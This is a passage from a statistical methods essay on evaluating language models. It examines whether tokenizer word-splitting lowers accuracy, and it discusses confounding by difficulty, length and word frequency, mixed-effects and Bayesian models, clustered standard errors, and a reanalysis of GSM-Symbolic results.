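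Correction can't fully solve the problem, because nobody can correct for unreported choices. Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the hypotheses are known in advance. Preregistration ensures this by having researchers publish the measure, the way of combining word penalties, the direction of the test, the datasets and the planned correction before they run the models.

Another remedy is to choose the measure on some datasets and test it on others. The published results allow a rough version of this test. On TREC, RTE, boolq and Geography, the contextual penalty with the three worst words is significant in 10 of 16 settings, and no other measure is significant in more. On CoNLL, GSM and MBPP, it is significant in 7 of 12 settings, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, so its link with wrong answers also holds on datasets that were not used to choose it.

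The number of split words no longer ranks first in those 12 settings. It is significant in 9 of them, while the number of tokens is significant in 11. Someone who had started with CoNLL, GSM and MBPP would have chosen the number of tokens as the best measure, and then found it significant in only 1 of the other 16 settings. The best measure seems to vary with the task, and text length may matter more in some tasks than others. A proper test would use new datasets, because anyone who divides up the present ones can already see how each measure performs on them.

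## Item difficulty as the rival explanation

Premise 3 of the causal argument is that differences in item difficulty do not explain why wrong answers have higher penalties. Pawar and colleagues compared right and wrong answers without holding any other property of the items fixed, so their tests can't rule difficulty out. Their results do allow one check, because they ran the same tests on the number of tokens, which mostly measures length, and longer texts may be harder for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer.

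### Length on GSM and CoNLL

This table gives the number of models, out of four, for which each measure is significant by the t-test:

| Dataset | Tokens | Split words | Contextual penalty, sum | Contextual penalty, mean | Contextual penalty, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| RTE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boolq | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Geography | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
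| CoNLL | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| GSM | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MBPP | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

On GSM, a set of school maths problems, the problems that models got wrong had more tokens for all four models, with every p-value below 0.0005. The contextual penalty with the three worst words was significant only for Phi. For Qwen, the p-values imply a gap of at least 0.33 standard deviations in the number of tokens, but only 0.07 in the penalty. Splitting words adds tokens, but the number of split words was significant only for Mistral (p = 0.047), so most of the extra tokens probably come from additional words, numbers and punctuation. Longer problems tend to contain more quantities and need more steps, which would be enough to cause more errors.

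On CoNLL, the name-finding dataset, the summed penalty is significant for every model and the averaged penalty for none. The scoring rule alone can produce this pattern, because a sentence counts as right only if the model finds every name in it. Suppose a model finds each name with a probability of 0.8, whether or not the tokenizer splits it. It will get 80% of one-name sentences right, but only 41% (0.8⁴) of four-name sentences.

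Now suppose that half of the sentences have one name, the other half have four, and the tokenizer splits every name. The sentences the model gets wrong will then contain 3.2 split names on average, and the ones it gets right will contain 2.0. Splitting does no harm in this example, but the summed penalty would be much higher for wrong answers. If the one-name and four-name sentences both have one name for every six words, the averaged penalty would be about the same for right and wrong answers.

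The perplexity results also fit this explanation. For Mistral and Llama, the CoNLL sentences with errors had significantly lower perplexity than the others (one-sided p-values of 0.999 and 0.994). A model usually predicts the later words of a sentence better because it has seen more context, so long sentences should have lower perplexity.

The averaged penalty isn't a fair test of the hypothesis either, because it can hide the effect of a single badly split name. The penalty based on the three worst words avoids this and is significant for all four models, but a sentence with more names has more chances to contain three badly split ones. It would be better to score each name separately and check whether the model misses split names more often than whole names in the same sentence.

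Length can't explain the results on boolq and Geography, where the token count is not significant for any model but the penalty with the three worst words is significant in seven of eight settings. But those datasets have other sources of difficulty. The Geography questions ask about places, and tokenizers are more likely to split the names of obscure places.

### Comparing words of the same length

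Stratification is the simplest way to hold a confounder fixed. Researchers group the items into strata, each containing items with the same value of the confounder, then compare items within each stratum and average the differences across strata.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* did this with answers to the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Players are given seven letters and have to find words of at least four letters that use only those letters and include a particular one. The 58 puzzles had 2,007 different answers. The study recorded how often 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini found each word. Pawar and colleagues looked at the input, but here the split words are in the expected answers, so the study tests whether splitting makes a word harder to produce.

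Without any control, splitting looks harmful. The models found 25.0% of the words that Qwen's tokenizer keeps whole, 17.9% of those with two tokens and 7.2% of those with three. But longer words have more tokens, and the models also found fewer of them. The gap between whole words and those with two tokens is smaller among words of equal length:

| Letters | Found, one token | Found, two tokens | Difference (points) |
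|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.7% | 29.7% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 27.1% | 21.9% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 15.0% | 13.7% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 12.6% | 9.1% | 3.5 |

The average difference between words of the same length, weighted by the number of words of each length, is 2.6 points, compared with 7.1 points for all words together. So length seems to account for most of the gap. The remaining 2.6 points may not come from splitting, because the study did not control for word frequency. Among six-letter words, those with a single token are probably more common.

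Partial correlation uses all the data at once instead of dividing it into groups. It measures how strongly two variables are related after removing the part of each that a straight line in a third variable can predict. For success s, number of tokens t and length l,

partial correlation of s and t = ( r_st − r_sl × r_tl ) / √( (1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_tl²) ),

where each r is an ordinary correlation between two of the variables. The correlation between tokens and length was 0.466. Working back from the study's results for the Qwen models, success had a correlation of about −0.44 with length and −0.21 with the number of tokens. If tokens mattered only because longer words have more of them, we would expect a correlation of −0.44 × 0.466, which is also −0.21. The partial correlation is therefore close to zero (−0.004, p = 0.845). Length still had a partial correlation of −0.399 with success when the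 number of tokens was held fixed.

Across all 39 configurations, the partial correlation for the number of tokens was −0.110, which is small but significant. The study attributes this to differences between the tokenizers of the three model families, but it counted every word's tokens with Qwen's tokenizer, which Claude and GPT don't use. It would be odd for splits made by Qwen's tokenizer to harm other models but not Qwen. More plausibly, words with more tokens are rarer, and Claude and GPT did worse on rare words of a given length.

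### Word frequency and matching

Word frequency is harder to hold fixed than length because it largely determines whether a tokenizer splits a word. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) measured its effect on grammar questions. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

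White and Arase generated 67,000 sentence pairs with common words and 67,000 with very rare ones, using the same 67 sentence patterns. They measured word frequency on the Zipf scale, where one point is a factor of ten and 3 means about one occurrence per million words. The common words had values from 3.5 to 5.5 and the very rare ones mostly from 1.2 to 2.2. Average accuracy across seven models fell from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with very rare ones. Sentences in both sets averaged just under eight words, but the average number of tokens rose from 9.7 to 14.0.

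The extra tokens might have caused the lower accuracy. White and Arase tested this by matching items. For each model and sentence pattern, they paired common-word items with rare-word items whose token counts differed by at most one, and discarded the items left over. All seven models still scored lower on the rare-word items, and the average gap grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Sentence length in tokens therefore can't explain why the models did worse on rare words.

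The larger figure may not be the better estimate. Matching kept only 33.6% of the pairs, and requiring exactly equal token counts kept 20.7%. The remaining items are unusual, because common-word sentences had to have relatively many tokens and rare-word sentences relatively few. The 1.5- and 2.4-point figures come from different sets of items, and White and Arase treat the matched result only as a robustness check.

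Matching on token count also excludes any loss of accuracy that rarity causes through splitting, so it doesn't measure rarity's total effect. Holding a mediator fixed is called over-control when the aim is to estimate the total effect. Matching was the right choice here because White and Arase wanted to know whether rarity lowers accuracy in some way other than through splitting.

The study shows that word frequency meets both conditions for confounding the link between word splitting and accuracy. Rare words have more tokens, and they reduce accuracy even when the token count stays the same. But the study doesn't show whether splitting also reduces accuracy. Testing that would require comparing split and unsplit words of equal frequency.

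The decline depended on the sentence pattern. On one pattern with passive verbs, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8%. Choosing "Splicers weren't readjusted" over "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowledge that *readjust* can take an object and *flounce* normally can't. On subject-verb agreement, where the word's ending is often enough to determine the answer, average accuracy rose from 83.4% to 85.8%. Rare words were more likely to be split in both cases, so the contrast suggests that limited knowledge of the words lowered accuracy more than splitting did.

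Splitting words into smaller tokens may even help with agreement. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), another benchmark on rare words, found that scores fell sharply from frequent to rare words. But it also suggests that if a tokenizer separates *cat* from its plural *-s*, a model may notice a grammatical error without recognising the word.

Rare words can also make the items worse. White and Arase asked three native speakers to judge 720 pairs. On the patterns where models had declined, the speakers chose the intended sentence in 97.7% of their decisions with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. They were unable to decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare ones. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. Measured this way, the models' decline on these patterns shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points when the researchers kept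 only the pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence. Without such a check, a researcher would attribute the whole 6.7 points to the models.

### Counting lists with more tokens

Researchers can hold difficulty constant when they build the test items, instead of adjusting for it afterwards. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* asked seven models to count the entries in lists of 3 to 15. At each length, every model received 20 lists of common words, 20 of rare words and 20 of random strings, along with some lists in other languages. In the example lists of 11 entries, Qwen's tokenizer produced 11 tokens for the common words, 31 for the rare words and 49 for the random strings.

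If extra tokens made counting harder, accuracy should fall from left to right in this table:

| Model | Common words | Rare words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 58% | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen 32B | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen 72B | 86% | 80% | 93% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 45% | 63% | 70% |
| Gemma 27B | 38% | 48% | 46% |
| OLMo 32B | 30% | 31% | 45% |
| Llama 70B | 43% | 71% | 54% |

Every model did better on random strings than on common words, and five of the seven did better on rare words. The random strings are distinctive, which may hide some harm from splitting, but this objection is weaker for the rare words. Counting also doesn't require a model to know what the words mean, so rarity is less likely to lower scores here than in a geography question.

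With common words, Qwen 32B's accuracy rose and fell as the lists got longer. The model was right on all the lists of 10 items, 5% of those with 11, 75% with 12, 25% with 13 and 85% with 14. A straight-line adjustment for length would miss this pattern and leave much of the difficulty uncontrolled. Comparing lists of exactly the same length avoids the problem.

### Fertility and training data across languages

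The hardest case is one in which the input factor and the confounder almost always occur together. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, studied AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, which professionals translated into 16 African languages. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in these languages than in English. For each of ten models and each subject, Lundin and colleagues fitted a line through the languages:

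accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × fertility.

The slope b₁ is the change in accuracy for each additional token per word. A slope of −0.185 is a loss of 18.5 percentage points. These are the results for seven of the models on the subjects with the steepest and the flattest average slopes:

| Model | Microeconomics: slope | p-value | Global facts: slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.185 | 0.002 | −0.084 | 0.022 |
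| Phi-4 | −0.184 | 0.003 | −0.015 | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.157 | 0.006 | −0.045 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.154 | 0.006 | −0.052 | 0.046 |
| GPT-4o | −0.150 | 0.096 | −0.063 | 0.261 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.129 | 0.074 | −0.011 | 0.827 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.088 | 0.251 | −0.002 | 0.952 |

All 50 slopes were negative. At the 5% level, 24 were significant, and 12 remained so after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. But the 50 regressions use the same languages, so their results are far from independent. Each regression also has few data points. The reported statistics imply 17, one more than the number of African languages. If the extra point is English, with its low fertility and high accuracy, it could make the slopes considerably steeper.

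Even a very reliable slope would not show that splitting lowers accuracy. A language with little text on the internet usually makes up a small share of the text used to build the vocabulary, so its words need more tokens. It also makes up a small share of the model's training text, so the model learns less of the language. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect the tokenizer, the shortage of data or both.

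Regression adjustment is the standard way to separate two such causes. It adds the confounder to the equation:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × fertility + b₂ × amount of training data + error.

The slope b₁ now compares languages that differ in fertility but have the same amount of training data. Lundin and colleagues did not fit this equation, and with so few languages the results would probably have been inconclusive. If fertility and training data had a correlation of −0.9 and the scatter around the line stayed the same, adding the second variable would multiply the standard error of b₁ by 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3. Llama's standard error for microeconomics would rise from 0.050 to 0.115, and its slope of −0.185, even if unchanged, would no longer be significant.

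*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) made this adjustment, though for a different outcome. It measured a direction in models' internal activations that is associated with the assistant persona, and compared the direction's length and its similarity to the English version across 30 languages. Fertility correlated negatively with both the length (−0.755) and the similarity (−0.875). After adjustment for each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, fertility no longer predicted the length (p = 0.544) but still predicted the similarity (p = 0.005), while the language's share predicted both. If accuracy behaves similarly, this adjustment could remove all or only part of fertility's apparent effect, depending on the task.

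Studying a single language doesn't remove the confounding either. *LAMB* (2026) compared models with 12 different tokenizers on Latin. Fertility correlated with scores for labelling parts of speech (−0.938) and finding names (−0.796). But a model with a tokenizer suited to Latin has often seen more Latin in training, and the paper considers fertility partly a by-product of this overlap. The paper's own model, whose tokenizer came from a different corpus than its training text, followed the pattern less closely, scoring well despite having the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models.

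A more informative comparison would use languages whose fertility is high for some reason other than a shortage of data. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes one such reason. Before merging characters, many tokenizers cut the text into chunks that may contain only letters, and their rules don't count Nepali vowel signs as letters. Merges can't cross these cuts, so Nepali words stay in small pieces. Changing this rule reduced fertility from 4.78 to 1.58 tokens per word. Under the old rule, raising Nepali's share of the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95% changed fertility by only 1.7%. The paper doesn't test whether models answer more questions correctly after the change, but it shows that fertility can vary independently of the amount of data.

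### Noisy proxies and unmeasured difficulty

Adjusting for a confounder works only as well as the researcher can measure it. White and Arase took their word frequencies from a public list, which may not match how often the models saw those words in training. Pawar and colleagues tested four models whose developers have not published the training text, so anyone adjusting those results for frequency would also need a proxy.

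An imperfect proxy for word rarity can make harmless splitting look harmful. Suppose that a word's true rarity correlates at −0.40 with right answers and at 0.70 with splitting, and that splitting itself has no effect. Splitting and right answers will then have a correlation of −0.28. Holding true rarity fixed would bring this to zero, but holding fixed a proxy that correlates at 0.8 with true rarity would leave a partial correlation of −0.13. This is slightly stronger than the −0.110 in the Spelling Bee study, which made no adjustment for rarity.

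Unmeasured confounders are a greater problem when the effect is small. For Llama on boolq, the contextual penalty correlates with right answers at only about −0.04. Any source of difficulty that correlates at 0.2 with the penalty and −0.2 with right answers could produce this on its own. Possible sources include rare words, complicated passages and ambiguous questions. Unmeasured difficulty can also hide a real harmful effect.

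Human success rates measure difficulty without depending on any tokenizer. The Spelling Bee study had these rates from 10,000 players for each puzzle, though some players may have used the game's hints. People and models tended to miss the same words, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. But people found *data* 91% of the time, while the models found it 6% of the time. Adjusting for human difficulty would therefore remove only the difficulty that people and models share.

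Premise 3 remains unproven for the seven datasets. The number of names in a sentence could explain the CoNLL results, problem length probably explains most of the GSM results, and the rarity of place names is a serious rival explanation for the Geography results. A better analysis would predict each answer from the number of split words while holding fixed the text's length in characters, the frequency of its rarest words and, on CoNLL, the number of names. It should not hold the number of tokens fixed, because that number is partly a result of splitting.

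Even this analysis would have few split and unsplit words of equal frequency to compare within one model. Models with different tokenizers provide more comparisons. Phi's tokenizer splits *Helsinki* and Qwen's doesn't, so comparing the two models on the same item holds every property of the text fixed, including unmeasured ones. The models still differ in skill and training, so a gap on one item could have many causes. With thousands of items, a mixed-effects model can estimate the effect of splitting together with each item's difficulty and each model's overall skill.

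## One statistical model for items, tasks and language models

Testing each of the 28 settings separately ignores that four language models answered the same items. A mixed model can analyse all the answers together. It is a regression that estimates the effect of interest while letting items, datasets or language models have their own random deviations.

### Ability, difficulty and the effect of splitting

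A regression that predicts the probability of a right answer directly can give values below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 80% to 1.39, and 20% to −1.39.

For model m and item i, the simplest version is

log-odds of a right answer = ability of m − difficulty of i + b × penalty of i for m.

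Here the penalty is the number of split words. If b is −0.4, each split word multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^−0.4, or 0.67. The loss in percentage points depends on the item. A model with an ability of 1.5 has a 73% chance of answering an item with a difficulty of 0.5, and one split word lowers that to 65%. On an easy item with a difficulty of −2, the chance falls only from 97% to 96%.

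The four abilities are fixed effects, which means the regression estimates a separate number for each model. Four answers per item are too few to estimate thousands of difficulties this way, so items usually get random intercepts. The regression assumes that the difficulties follow a normal distribution, estimates their spread, and pulls the less certain estimates towards the average.

Random intercepts also assume that an item's difficulty is unrelated to its penalty. This is probably false here, because rare words tend to raise both. The estimate of b then combines a comparison between different items, which difficulty distorts, with a comparison between models on the same item. To separate them, researchers can replace the penalty with two terms, the item's average penalty across the models and each model's deviation from that average. The coefficient of the deviation uses only the comparison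 within items.

### Two tokenizers and one item

That comparison is possible because one model's tokenizer can split a word that another's keeps whole, as Phi's and Qwen's do with *Helsinki*. In this invented example, item 1 contains a word that only model A's tokenizer splits, and item 2 contains no words that either model's tokenizer splits. Model A has an ability of 1.0 and model B has an ability of 1.5. Item 1 has a difficulty of 1.0 and item 2 has a difficulty of −0.5. A split word lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.4.

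| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.4 (40%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| Model B | 0.5 (62%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| A minus B | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Comparing model A's results on the two items gives a difference of −1.9, most of which is due to the items' difficulty. Comparing the two models on item 1 gives −0.9. This removes the difficulty, which is the same for both models, but still includes model A's lower ability. On item 2, which has no split word, the difference between the models is −0.5. Subtracting this leaves −0.9 − (−0.5) = −0.4, the effect of splitting.

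The calculation fails if the models differ in their knowledge of particular items. If splitting were harmless, but model A's training text contained less about the subject of item 1 and this lowered A's log-odds on that item by 0.4, the table would look the same. Using more items solves the problem only if these gaps are unrelated to which words the tokenizer splits. They may well be related, because a developer who collects more text about Finland may use it both to train the model and to build the vocabulary.

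Models differ considerably on particular items. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) broke down the uncertainty in average scores on the MMLU knowledge test. Differences in difficulty between questions of the same category accounted for 72.2% of it, and the tendency of models to do unusually well or badly on particular questions accounted for 10.5%. The scores were averages over three models, which reduces the second component to a third of its size for a single model. For a single model, it would be more than two fifths as large as the first. Comparing models on the same item removes the first component but not the second.

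Comparing two models whose tokenizers split different words can partly test whether splitting lowers scores. If it does, model A should do relatively worse on words that only its tokenizer splits, and model B on words that only B's tokenizer splits. If model A is instead weaker on rare subjects, it should do relatively worse on both sets of words. Phi and Mistral would suit this test better than Phi and Qwen, because Phi's and Mistral's vocabularies are about the same size.

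The method also needs many items. When each model answers once, an item on which both are right or both are wrong says nothing about the difference between them. Take 1,000 items, 500 of which have a word that only model A's tokenizer splits. These invented counts show how often exactly one model was right:

| | Only A right | Only B right | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word split for A only | 37 | 91 | −0.90 |
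| No split words | 51 | 84 | −0.50 |

The estimated effect is again −0.4. Its standard error is √(1/37 + 1/91 + 1/51 + 1/84), or 0.26, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.92 to +0.12. Detecting an effect of this size with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 3,400 items.

This comparison, like the one between right and wrong answers, is mainly relevant to the vocabulary effect. But the two models differ in much more than one vocabulary entry.

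### Letting the effect vary

So far, b has been the same for every dataset and every model. Random slopes relax this:

effect of a split word = b + deviation of the dataset + deviation of the model.

The regression estimates the average effect b and how widely the deviations spread. Leaving out the deviations makes the results look more certain than they are. Suppose the estimates of b average −0.15 across seven datasets, each with a standard error of 0.10. If the true effect were the same in every dataset, the standard error of the average would be 0.10/√7, or 0.038, and the 95% interval would run from −0.22 to −0.08.

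If the true effects differ between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error becomes √((0.30² + 0.10²)/7), or 0.12, and the interval runs from −0.44 to +0.14. Adding items to the datasets would barely reduce the standard error, which can't fall below 0.30/√7, or 0.11. The narrow interval is right for the average over these seven datasets, but much too narrow for tasks in general.

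In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about images, using 48 ways of formatting the options. Their regression had a random intercept for each pair of model and dataset but no random slopes. They estimated that writing the option letters as "(A)" instead of "A)" lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points.

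The effect of formatting differed greatly between models, however. Some tokenizers fuse the letter with its bracket, so the letter has no token of its own. In formats where this happened, accuracy changed by −43.4% for LLaVA-1.5, −30.6% for LLaVA-OV, −18.3% for Qwen2-VL, −5.0% for Phi-3.5, +0.9% for Qwen2.5-VL and +4.2% for Phi-4, an average of −15.4%. If these six models were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average effect across all models would run from −35% to +4%. Fusing the letter clearly hurt some models, but six are too few to establish that average.

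The tokenizer of the seventh model, Gemma-3, never fused the letters, and Gemma-3's accuracy varied least between formats. Rosenthal and colleagues take this as evidence that a well-designed tokenizer makes results more robust. The evidence is weak because Gemma-3 differs from the other models in many ways, and two of the models whose tokenizers did fuse the letters lost no accuracy.

Other studies include random slopes. *DEPART* (2026) analyses seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages and gives each model its own slope for fertility. Its other input factors describe only the language, so each gets one slope for all models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) lets the effect of model size differ between model families, and warns that confidence intervals are too narrow if the regression ignores such groupings. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model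 accuracy* (2025) compares four languages and finds that letting the effect of language differ between items significantly improves the fit.

### Answers that are not independent

One ordinary regression without item intercepts, fitted to all four models' answers to the Geography questions, would treat the 11,516 answers as independent. But they answer only 2,879 different questions, and models tend to fail on the same ones.

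Clustered standard errors correct for this. Miller brought the technique from the social sciences to language model evaluation in 2024, for benchmarks with several questions about one passage or several translations of one question. For an average score s̄ over n questions,

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If all answers in a group always agree, each group counts as one observation.

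Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio shows how many independent questions would give the same precision:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

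Clustering the standard errors widens the interval but leaves the estimate unchanged. If items with split words are harder because their words are rare, the interval will have the right width but the estimate will still be misleading. Comparing models within items changes the estimate.

Item intercepts can also make comparisons between models more precise. Mandujano Reyes shows that a regression with a fixed effect for each model and a random effect for each question reproduces Miller's paired comparison when there are two models, and extends it to any number. In the comparison of six models on MMLU-Pro, the first regression had random intercepts for the 14 subjects but not for the questions, and gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding an intercept for each question reduced the standard error to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from paired tests. Reaching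 the same precision without the question intercepts would require about 46% more questions.

A subject intercept has little effect on such comparisons because it shifts every model's score by the same amount. The question intercepts help because they remove each question's shared difficulty from the noise. A test for any difference among the six models gave a p-value of 0.013 when it ignored which answers belonged to the same question, and 0.0005 when it accounted for this.

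The choice between two reasonable methods still affected one result. Three differences remained significant in the corrected paired tests, but only two of them were significant in the mixed model. The third had a p-value of 0.0034 in the mixed model, just above the significance threshold of 0.0033.

### Which items, tasks and models a conclusion covers

If items are treated as random, the conclusion is about generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider population of similar questions, rather than benchmark accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws this distinction and uses mixed models to analyse 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because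 they allow for a different draw of questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. According to NIST, they require more assumptions, but researchers can check some of these against the data. The models also estimate each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, which is another reason not to rely on human judgements alone when adjusting for difficulty.

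Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the table task than on the fallacy task, but they were more consistent when they answered the same question again. An input factor such as splitting can explain only differences between questions, because the text stays the same when a question is repeated.

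Models and datasets are harder to treat as random. Messing treats items and prompts as random but models as fixed, because researchers choose models deliberately and usually don't want to generalize to a population of models. Four models are also too few to estimate precisely how much their effects vary. Even if they were a random sample, the true standard deviation of their effects could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. For seven datasets, it could be from 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate.

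Pawar and colleagues' results therefore support conclusions about how the four models they tested would answer new items like those in the seven datasets. A random slope for datasets roughly estimates how the effect might vary on other tasks, but they chose the datasets rather than drawing them at random. They also used only one dataset per task, so a weak result on RTE could be due to textual entailment in general or to RTE in particular. Extending the conclusions to today's leading models would require new data, because changing the regression would not be enough.

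Hierarchical Bayesian models are one way to handle so few groups. Researchers choose a prior distribution in advance to describe which values they consider plausible for each quantity, including the spread between datasets, and then update it with the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends this approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each.

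The estimates for different datasets inform one another, which statisticians call partial pooling:

pooled estimate = w × the setting's own estimate + (1 − w) × the overall average,

w = spread² / ( spread² + SE² ).

Suppose the average loss per standard deviation of penalty is 1.5 percentage points, with a spread of 1 point between settings. Qwen's estimated loss on MBPP was 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. Because this estimate is so uncertain, its weight w is only 0.15, and the pooled estimate is 1.7 points, close to the average. Phi's estimated loss on RTE was 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. This more precise estimate has a weight of 0.69, so the pooled estimate of 0.8 points stays closer to Phi's own result.

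The framework also weights tasks differently than a simple average over items does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. Averaging over all items gives 78%, largely because there were more reasoning items. Luettgau and colleagues report an overall estimate of about 66%, midway between the two domains. Similarly, if the effect of splitting were averaged over all answers, boolq, with 3,200 items, would have more than seven times the influence of MBPP, with 427.

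Their rule for treating two models as equivalent is unsafe. It requires only that the narrower of the two models' intervals lie entirely inside the wider one. With little data, an interval can be so wide that it contains almost any other, even if the models differ substantially. Showing equivalence requires a margin, the largest difference that counts as negligible, whether or not the analysis is Bayesian.

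### Prompts and judges

The wording of the instructions adds uncertainty that more items can't remove. Messing showed this with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, which several language models judged using differently worded prompts. Once the sample reached 2,000 pairs, a 95% confidence interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the interval kept narrowing around the result for that one combination.

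How much of the uncertainty comes from the prompt depends on the benchmark. On a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and the prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty. A fifth prompt didn't ask for a letter as the answer, which caused many responses to be cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%.

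Pawar and colleagues' scoring needs no judge, and all items in a dataset have the same instructions. A prompt that lowers every item's log-odds equally doesn't affect a comparison between items. But a prompt could change how much splitting matters, for example if it includes an instruction to repeat the question before answering. Testing this would require several prompts per dataset and a random slope for prompts.

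### Changed names and numbers in maths problems

The debate about GSM-Symbolic involves most of these issues. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school maths problems from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 variants of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models. They found that scores were generally lower on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning ability.

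Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of these models, all with openly available weights. They fitted this regression for each model separately:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + template intercept + b × variant,

where *variant* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a changed one. The template intercept is random and represents the difficulty that an original shares with its 50 variants.

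They obtained p-values and confidence intervals by bootstrapping. For each model, they drew 100 templates at random with replacement, kept all the problems from each, and refitted the regression. They repeated this 2,000 times, discarded fits that failed to converge, and checked how often the estimated effect fell on the other side of zero. Drawing whole templates matters because the regression has no random slopes. If changing the numbers lowers scores on some templates but not on others, the estimates vary more between draws and the interval widens.

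The original analysis used standard errors from a single fit, which don't account for such variation. The two methods disagreed on significance in 14 of 132 cases, and in 11 of those only the single fit gave a significant result. Failed convergence may explain five of the 11, and missing random slopes could explain some of the rest.

Eight of the 20 models had a significantly lower score on the variants. After a Holm correction across the 20 models, only phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, still did. The table lists all eight, with the odds ratio (the factor by which changing a problem multiplies the odds of a right answer) before and after adjustment for the size of the numbers:

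| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | p-value | Adjusted odds ratio | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | < 0.001 | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
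| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.133 |

The effect looks larger in the odds ratios than in the accuracies. For phi-2, the regression gives an odds ratio of 0.23, while calculating it directly from the two accuracies gives 0.44. The regression's figure applies within a single template. If phi-2 had a 50% chance of being correct on a template, the change would lower that chance to 19%. But many templates are so easy or so hard for phi-2 that the change makes little difference, which reduces the overall gap in accuracy.

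Długosz and colleagues conclude that the decline is much less common than the original study implied. Their results support the weaker claim that 100 original problems are too few to establish a decline for most individual models. For example, Gemma 2 27B is not among the eight models, but the interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which is compatible with a steeper decline than most of the eight showed.

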